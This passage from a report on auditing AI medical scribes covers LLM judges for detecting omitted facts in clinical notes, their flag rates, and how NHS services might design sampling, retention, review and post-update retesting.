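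*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to measure omissions in patient histories. The software listed the facts in a conversation, checked which were missing from the summary, and weighted each one by its importance to the possible diagnoses. For example, a trip to Vermont matters little if a patient is just tired, but could be critical if the doctor suspects Lyme disease. Three doctors agreed with the software on 80% of decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of those about its importance. They saw some of the software's answers before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

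The team behind *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether the same idea could make a judge useful. Its first version is a series of separate steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent, and the software looks again for any it marked absent.
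4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This version flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it quickly.

The last step matters because an average score would hide an omission. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the score. On a smaller set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 2.7 times as many omissions as the average score did at the same false-alarm rate.

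The second version came from one of the automated prompt searches. Its prompt had the model list the facts and check them one by one, but this worked poorly until the researchers let the model reason before answering. The model then gave nearly every clean note 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. By majority vote over three runs, this version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. It costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the first version, but it returns only a score, so the clinician has to search for the problem.

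A list of facts helps more when the judge checks each fact separately. On 151 pairs that the researchers had kept back, a judge without a list scored 0.570 for omissions. It scored 0.634 when given a list but still asked for one overall score, and 0.786 when asked for a separate verdict on each fact.

The step-by-step version is weak at finding false statements, because adding one to a note does not remove any true facts. Its paired score for added or altered content was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so a service would need to run an ordinary judge alongside it.

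Hossain and colleagues went further and used a list of missing items to revise the note. Their software extracted medical concepts from the transcript, found those missing from the draft, and told a language model to add a sentence for each one the transcript supported. The revised notes included more of the claims in the clinicians' own notes, by up to seven percentage points. But the software did not filter the missing concepts by importance, so it could also add details that a good note should leave out.

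### How many flags would be right?

How often a flag is right depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes (20%) have an important omission. The step-by-step version would correctly flag about 49 of them (24.6% of 200) and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 800 (2.7%). So 49 of its 71 flags, or 69%, would be right. The table shows the same calculation for other omission rates.

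| Notes with an omission, out of 1,000 | Version | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Step by step | 12 | 26 | 32% | 38 |
| 50 | Single prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% | 32 |
| 200 | Step by step | 49 | 22 | 69% | 151 |
| 200 | Single prompt | 74 | 50 | 60% | 126 |
| 500 | Step by step | 123 | 14 | 90% | 377 |
| 500 | Single prompt | 185 | 31 | 86% | 315 |

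If 20% of notes have an omission, someone who reread 71 notes chosen at random would expect to find about 14 with one, so the flags make a search much more efficient. The absence of a flag is much less informative, because 151 (16%) of the 929 notes that the step-by-step version would leave unflagged would still have an omission, not much below the original 20%. A clinician who took "no flag" to mean "nothing missing" could be less safe than one with no judge.

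### What happened on real scribe notes

These calculations assume that each faulty note has one planted omission and that the others are complete. Notes from commercial scribes are messier. The researchers also ran both versions on 261 notes from their study of three products. Their reviewers had upheld an omission in 87 of these notes and no error in the other 174.

| Version | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
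|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, only 37% of the step-by-step version's flags and 32% of the single prompt's would be right. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, because the reviewers had a strict standard for what counted as an omission and let many arguable gaps pass. The step-by-step version flagged 45 notes that had an upheld omission, and in 34 of them it identified the same missing fact as the reviewers.

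When the researchers lowered the single prompt's cut-off for these notes, its false-alarm rate fell to 5.2% and its detection rate was 32.2%. They appear to have chosen the new cut-off using the same notes they scored, which would make the result look better than it should. They did not adjust the step-by-step version, so its detection rate on real notes at an acceptable false-alarm rate is unknown.

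*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds more systematically. A service labels the errors in a sample of its own documents, and the method then chooses thresholds that should keep missed errors below a target. The software highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. When the target was to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average, it had to highlight 29% of the sentences in outpatient conversations and 62% to 66% of those in hospital records. Highlighting is little help to a clinician who still has to read two-thirds of a long record.

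Three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half with the system's help. With help, the clinician or the software pointed out 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% without it, and reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes omissions that the software highlighted and the clinician may have ignored. Clinicians themselves marked 60.3% with help, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. An automated check of the edited summaries found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts in both groups. Reviews took about 11 minutes each, far longer than most clinicians spend on a scribe's draft.

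### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions rarely flag an omission when the main statement of a fact is missing but the note still mentions the fact elsewhere. The step-by-step version flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. Across the full set of pairs, the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases.

A doctor who looks only under the usual heading could therefore miss the fact, such as a penicillin allergy recorded only in the history. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, so that a fact in the wrong section counts as misplaced instead of present, but they have not tested this.

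### Errors the writer and the checker share

A judge that checks a note only against the transcript will miss any mistake in the transcript, such as the misheard ramipril dose in the cough example. A fact-listing judge would put the wrong dose on its list and might flag a clinician's correction as an error.

A judge may also overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the note, especially if one company made both. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini write some of their summaries, and the rate of missed errors stayed within the target. But GPT-5-mini was also the judge and GPT-5 supplied the labels, so an error that both models overlooked would not have counted. When the researchers corrupted the labels in a separate test to match the judge's mistakes, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged invention rose to 27%, against a target of 15%.

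The test of the step-by-step version has a similar weakness, because the model that listed its facts had also helped build the answer key. A cruder fact-listing judge, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored about as well on omissions. This suggests that most of the benefit came from listing the facts, not from using a model that had helped build the answer key.

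The choice of model can still change the list. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found that some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Models also differ in which facts they rate as important. When two models graded the importance of the same details for the omission benchmark, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 between two models that had a written grading guide.

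### When clinicians disagree with each other

Human labels would avoid some of these problems, but clinicians can disagree about which omissions matter. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label the same 15 notes from outpatient conversations, then scored the same set of software highlights against each clinician's labels. The software left an average of 6.7% of omissions unhighlighted by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, so it met the 15% target with only one set of labels.

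Severity is just as contentious. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a physician on the research team regraded ten missing facts that the step-by-step version had treated as critical. The physician called only one critical at first, and six after a second look with more context, though all ten seemed clinically important. A stricter definition of "critical" would produce fewer flags, so a service that buys such a judge also has to decide whose definition to use.

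## How should a health service audit its AI scribe?

An AI judge can screen every note cheaply, but it misses most omissions, so people still have to check a sample of notes against the consultations. NHS England tells health services to carry out audits but lets them choose the method.

### What NHS England asks for

In guidance last updated in July 2026, NHS England says organisations should find out what evidence a supplier has on its scribe's accuracy before buying it, including the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". After launch, they should carry out "ongoing audits of clinical documentation", review incident reports, and collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

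Fox and colleagues describe the supplier's error rate and the audits as requirements, but their document is guidance, not law. They also tell adopters to complete the paperwork for DCB0160, an NHS clinical safety standard, including a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. In a letter to NHS leaders, NHS England and the MHRA added that contracts should let organisations monitor performance and audit compliance, "including at AI model update milestones".

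None of this includes a sample size, a schedule or a definition of an error. NHS England plans to publish more guidance during 2026 and 2027, including on evaluation and monitoring. Until then, each service has to design its own audit, partly from methods researchers have tried and partly from untested proposals.

### Before the scribe goes live

Before relying on the supplier's error rate, the service should ask what its denominator is and what standard reviewers used to count errors. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that the supplier had counted a gap only if the missing information was major or critical. Fox and colleagues also suggest asking which of the common errors in their study the supplier has measured and which it has fixed.

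NHS England's register of suppliers doesn't answer these questions. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

The service has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, although Ontario's buyers gave accuracy only 4% of the points at that stage. The contract should guarantee access to recordings or transcripts, a log of clinicians' edits to each note, and notice of every model update. Services can't assume that suppliers will provide these. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested. In Taylor's pilot, because of technical problems, the supplier could provide note-level editing data for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

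Next, the service should list the classes of error its reviewers will count. Omission, insertion, wrong output and misplaced text cover most errors, and framing needs its own class. If reviewers do not look for a class of error, the service should report it as "not measured" instead of zero, as Fox and colleagues did for stigmatising language.

The service also needs a review standard, and preferably two, one strict and one lenient. Fox and colleagues showed that the choice of standard can change the share of notes counted as having an error from about a quarter to nearly all, so people are likely to misread a single published figure. The strict figure is more useful for judging danger, and the lenient one for estimating how much clinicians have to correct.

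The service should decide how it will judge the notes before anyone reviews them, so that nobody can choose the standard that gives the most convenient result. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) proposes that organisations register their evaluation plans before they introduce a scribe.

### Keeping recordings without breaking a promise

Reviewers need a recording or transcript to check a note against, but privacy rules favour deleting both. *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England's data protection guidance from March 2026, allows a service to delete them once a clinician has signed the note, unless it needs them longer "to monitor the safety and accuracy of the tool". An audit appears to fall within that exception.

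However, the same guidance suggests a script in which the clinician tells the patient that the recording will be deleted after the notes have been checked. A service that used this script and then kept recordings for an audit would break that promise. It could change the script to something like "We delete most recordings once I have checked the notes, but we keep a few for three months to test the tool." The privacy notice should explain this too.

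A service has good reasons not to keep every recording. Recordings can include remarks about relatives, or a disclosure of abuse that the clinician deliberately left out of the note. Patients have a right to a copy of any recording the service still holds, and NHS England says the service must pause deletion once a patient asks for one. Patients can also object to continued storage. Auditors should count these objections, because a sample that loses many sensitive consultations will no longer represent the clinic.

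A reasonable compromise is for software to decide at random, as each consultation ends, whether to include it in a small audit sample, before anyone knows whether the note contains an error. The service would keep the sampled recordings until the audit was finished and delete the rest on the usual schedule.

The supplier can still delete recordings and transcripts before the service audits them. The product that Harvey and colleagues tested in Hawaii deleted both after 30 days, so at the end of a quarter, those from about two-thirds of the quarter's consultations would be gone. A service using such a product would have to move its sample into its own storage every week or two. If a product stores neither recordings nor transcripts, the service would have to record the sampled consultations separately.

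This compromise does little for a patient who disputes a note six months later, because the recording will probably no longer exist. Keeping every recording longer would help that patient but increase the privacy risk for everyone else. NHS England does not set a retention period for audits.

### Choosing which notes to check

Software should choose which notes to audit, because clinicians might avoid their worst ones or run out of time. The notes should come from real visits, not simulated ones. A reviewer with a recording of the visit can find errors in a note without knowing how the model works, although Harvey and colleagues say independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary.

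A purely random sample may include very few of the riskiest visits, so the service should sample more of them:

- telephone consultations, because some scribes have invented examinations for them
- visits with an interpreter, because a scribe can repeat the interpreter's mistakes
- visits with several people in the room, which some GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* associated with more errors
- visits by patients with complicated histories or many medicines

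Interpreted visits need a reviewer who understands both languages. Ekstrom looked at six published evaluations of scribes in real clinics, and none reported results by language and demographic group.

Ekstrom suggests comparing groups of patients at each stage of the software, in order. Reviewers first measure transcription errors by language, accent and dialect, then check whether the software attributed speech to the right person, and finally look for omissions in the note. If two groups have equally good transcripts but one group's notes leave out more, the problem is probably in how the language model writes the note.

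The sample should also cover every type of clinic that uses the scribe. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation of four products at an NHS trust in Oxford, in which accuracy depended more on the clinical workflow than on the product.

Checking extra high-risk visits makes the overall error rate look worse than it is, so the service has to weight the results. For example, if 10% of visits are high-risk and reviewers check 200 ordinary notes and 100 high-risk ones, the high-risk notes make up a third of the sample but should count for only 10% of the overall rate.

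| Type of visit | Share of all visits | Notes checked | Notes with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| High-risk | 10% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Adding the rows gives 80 errors in 300 notes, or 26.7%. Weighting each rate by its share of visits gives 22% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%), which is the better estimate for the whole service.

### How many notes are enough?

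The right audit depends on what the service wants to know. Fifty notes are enough to find common problems, because an error that affects 5% of notes has a 92% chance of appearing in at least one of them.

Estimating an error rate takes more notes. Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 notes and found a strict error rate of 27.8% (95% confidence interval 20.5% to 36.6%). They say a sample of that size gives a rough estimate of a product's error rate but cannot distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points. A service would need about 320 notes to estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points either way.

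Comparisons need even more notes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 20%, a service would need about 290 notes in each group, whether it is comparing two products or the same product before and after a change.

Even 290 is too few if many of the notes come from the same clinicians. One clinician's notes tend to resemble each other because the clinician uses the same phone, sits in the same place and sees similar patients. The service therefore learns less from 20 notes from one clinician than from one note from each of 20 clinicians. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of notes per clinician and ρ measures how alike one clinician's notes are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that ρ is 0.05 and that each clinician is in only one group.

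| Notes per clinician | Multiply by | Notes needed per group | Clinicians needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 348 | 70 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 421 | 43 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 566 | 29 |

The value of 0.05 is a guess, but a service could estimate its own from its first audit. Checking a few notes from many clinicians is generally better than checking many notes from a few.

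Rare, serious errors are the hardest to rule out. If reviewers find none in 300 notes, the true rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 affected notes a year in a service that produces 100,000.

### Reviewing the draft and the signed note

The reviewers should check both the scribe's draft and the note the clinician signed, because they need both to tell which errors the scribe made and which the clinician corrected or added. Suppose they check 300 consultations under the strict standard and find an error in 90 of the drafts, and 50 of those notes still have an error after sign-off. In six other consultations, the clinician added an error to a draft that had none.

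Of the signed notes, 56 (19%) have an error, and clinicians fixed 40 of the 90 faulty drafts (44%). An audit of signed notes alone would find the 19% error rate but not show whether it came from bad drafts or poor checking. The supplier needs to fix bad drafts, while poor checking may mean that clinicians need more time.

Reviewers should not know which version they are reading. The service can put both versions in the same plain format and give each reviewer only one version of any consultation. Reviewers should mark any statement the recording does not support and ask the clinician soon after the visit whether it came from an examination the clinician did not describe aloud.

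To learn whether the scribe has improved the record, the service also needs a sample of clinicians' usual notes, checked in the same way. It has to start collecting them well before launch. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of notes, partly because the researchers had to gather them before the trial's scheduled start. If the service introduces the scribe in stages, clinicians still waiting for it can provide the comparison notes. Patients would probably have to give explicit consent to being recorded for this comparison, because NHS England treats consent as implied only when the recording helps with the patient's own care.

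Two clinicians should independently grade the severity of each error, using a written scale with local examples. The 0-to-5 scale from Taylor's pilot is a starting point. Its physicians gave a 2 to electrocardiogram results recorded as echocardiogram results, and a 4 to a wrong dose in the plan. These grades reflect individual judgement, so the scale needs local calibration.

The service should report how many errors got each grade instead of averaging the grades. Taylor's pilot also gave each note a total out of 4, with one point available for each of four types of error and 0.2 deducted for each step of severity. A note with a single omission graded 5 could seriously harm someone, but it would score 3.0, the same as a note that mostly needs tidying because it has an omission graded 2, an invention graded 2 and a stray detail graded 1.

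Because these are real patients' notes, reviewers who find a serious error must get the record corrected straight away. They should also check whether anyone has already acted on the error.

### Planted errors and edit logs

An audit of 300 notes may contain no serious errors, so it may not show whether clinicians would catch a wrong dose or a false allergy. To test this, the service can plant such errors in draft notes. Biro and colleagues did this with draft messages to patients, but using the method for routine checks of scribe notes is still only a proposal. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share that clinicians catch to within ten percentage points either way. The service should run the test in a training copy of the record system, so that a planted error cannot reach a patient's record.

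Edit logs cover every note, so they can reveal changes that a small sample would miss. Taylor recommends tracking the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, as early signs that they are checking less carefully. Suppose the share of unedited notes rises from 15% to 30% in six months. The drafts may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped reading them. If the audit shows that the drafts' error rate hasn't changed, less careful checking is the more likely explanation.

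Comparisons between specialties can mislead. In Taylor's pilot, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in each note, while family doctors changed 8.3%. That difference could reflect worse drafts, different habits or the small number of specialist notes, so comparing each specialty with its own earlier results is safer.

### Corrections from patients

Patients can find errors that a reviewer with a recording may miss. Among the very serious mistakes that patients described to Bell and colleagues, 23 involved information about the wrong patient and 24 were about the physical examination, including records of examinations that patients said never took place.

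How the service asks patients for corrections greatly affects how many it receives. Bell and colleagues asked patients directly whether they had ever found a mistake in their notes, and about one in five said yes. The Swedish comment function that Hagström and colleagues studied relied on patients to come forward, and only 659 did so in six years, in a region of about 400,000 people. Patients had to switch the function on each time they logged in, and the region did not advertise it widely.

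The purpose of the comment feature was also unclear, and 57.3% of the comments were not about the content of a note. Some patients used the feature to report symptoms or ask for medicine, although staff were not required to read the comments. This could be dangerous if a patient reported something urgent and assumed that a doctor had seen it.

A better design would put a question beside each note, such as "Is anything in this note wrong or missing?", and send the answers to a named person who has to reply. It should also tell patients where to report symptoms instead. People in the UK have a legal right to ask for inaccurate data about them to be corrected, so the service already needs a way to handle these requests.

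A health service should not estimate its AI scribe's error rate from patients' corrections, because some groups report far fewer mistakes than others. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 25.6% of patients with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those who had not studied beyond high school. Patients who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake, after adjustment for other differences. Their notes may well have contained just as many errors. The service could phone a sample of these patients with an interpreter and go through their notes with them.

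### Incident reports

Staff in England report safety incidents through local systems that feed a national one, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. With a local tag for incidents involving an AI scribe, a health service could find and count them. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro go further and suggest mandatory incident reporting for generative AI in medicine.

A tag works only if the person who reports the incident knows that a scribe was involved. A doctor who discovers a wrong dose eight months later may see only a colleague's signature. NHS England recommends adding a line to each letter or summary saying that a scribe helped write it. If the scribe is not connected to the record system, staff can add the code for "Audio Dictation" to the entry, though that code would also fit ordinary dictation. Recording the product's name and the consultation date would make it easier to trace a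 fault to a particular update.

### Testing again after an update

A supplier can change the model or its instructions overnight, so last year's audit may not apply to the current software. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro list periodic re-evaluation after updates as one way regulators could respond. A service can also re-evaluate the software itself in two ways.

One way to audit an AI scribe is to keep a fixed set of recordings and play them to the scribe after each update. Because the consultations stay the same, differences between patients cannot explain a change in the errors. Using actors avoids storing patients' data, and the set can include paired conversations that test whether the clinician's stated suspicion changes the history in the note. The service should also run the set every few months in case the supplier updates the scribe without announcing it.

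*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) shows that this is practical. It describes tests of seven versions of a note-writing agent on the same 823 cases, 736 of which came from recordings of real consultations. Each version wrote ten notes per case. The tests also measured technical failures, such as output in the wrong format, which affected 6.6% of attempts to generate a note.

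Before attributing a change in results to an update, the service should run the same version twice to see how much the results vary without one. The method used to find errors can also give different results from run to run. Fox and colleagues ran their AI reviewers only once, and they warn against treating a gap between two runs as a difference between products until someone has measured that variation.

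The other way is to check a small sample of live notes every month, with a rule agreed in advance for when to investigate. Suppose 20% of notes usually contain an error, so a sample of 50 would have about ten such notes. The service might decide to investigate if it finds 17 or more.

| True error rate that month | Chance of finding 17 or more |
|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 1.4% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 84% |

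This rule would rarely raise a false alarm and would usually catch a doubling of the error rate within a month. It would miss a rise to 30% about two times in three, but if the higher rate continued, it would have about a 68% chance of catching it within three months. The service should also decide beforehand what an investigation involves, such as checking another 200 notes, and who has the authority to suspend the scribe.

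### What has been tried, and what it costs

Researchers have tried several parts of this audit, but mostly one at a time and on a small scale.

| Step | Tried or proposed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians rate their own drafts | Taylor, on 356 drafts from real visits | Median of 38 seconds to enter each rating |
| AI models search notes for errors | Fox and colleagues, on 565 notes from recorded, simulated or scripted consultations | About $530 |
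| Retesting each version on fixed cases | *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, on about 57,000 notes | About $25,000 |
| Scoring AI and usual notes from the same visits | *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, on 18 pairs | No figure |
| Patients comment on their notes | Hagström and colleagues, in one Swedish region | No figure |
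| Blind checks of draft and signed notes against recordings | Proposed | No figure |
| Planted errors in scribe notes | Proposed, though tried with messages to patients | No figure |

The $25,000 is about $3,600 per version, or 43 cents per note. At that price, a service that generated ten notes from each of 50 test recordings would pay a little over $200 per update, plus staff time. If the scribe takes audio through a microphone, the service also has to play each recording in real time, so playing 50 ten-minute consultations ten times each would take about 83 hours on one device.

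The AI search by Fox and colleagues costs little because it needs few people. But using it on real consultations would mean sending every full transcript and note to two outside AI companies, and the service would need data agreements with both. The service could remove patients' identities first, but it should replace each name with a false one and use that same false name in both the transcript and the note. If it blanked the names out, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the scribe had invented one.

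Human reviewers take much longer. Clinicians who tested Bedi and colleagues' software took about 11 minutes per document. At that speed, checking the draft and the signed note from 300 consultations once each would take about 110 hours, not counting the time needed to listen to recordings or grade errors.

A practice with three GPs could not find that time, though a hospital trust could. NHS England says organisations that lack the tools to meet its safety standards should ask for help from their integrated care board, which plans NHS services for the area. Ten practices that use the same product and templates could each contribute 30 consultations to a shared audit. This would give them a usable estimate of the product's error rate, although each practice would learn little about its own.
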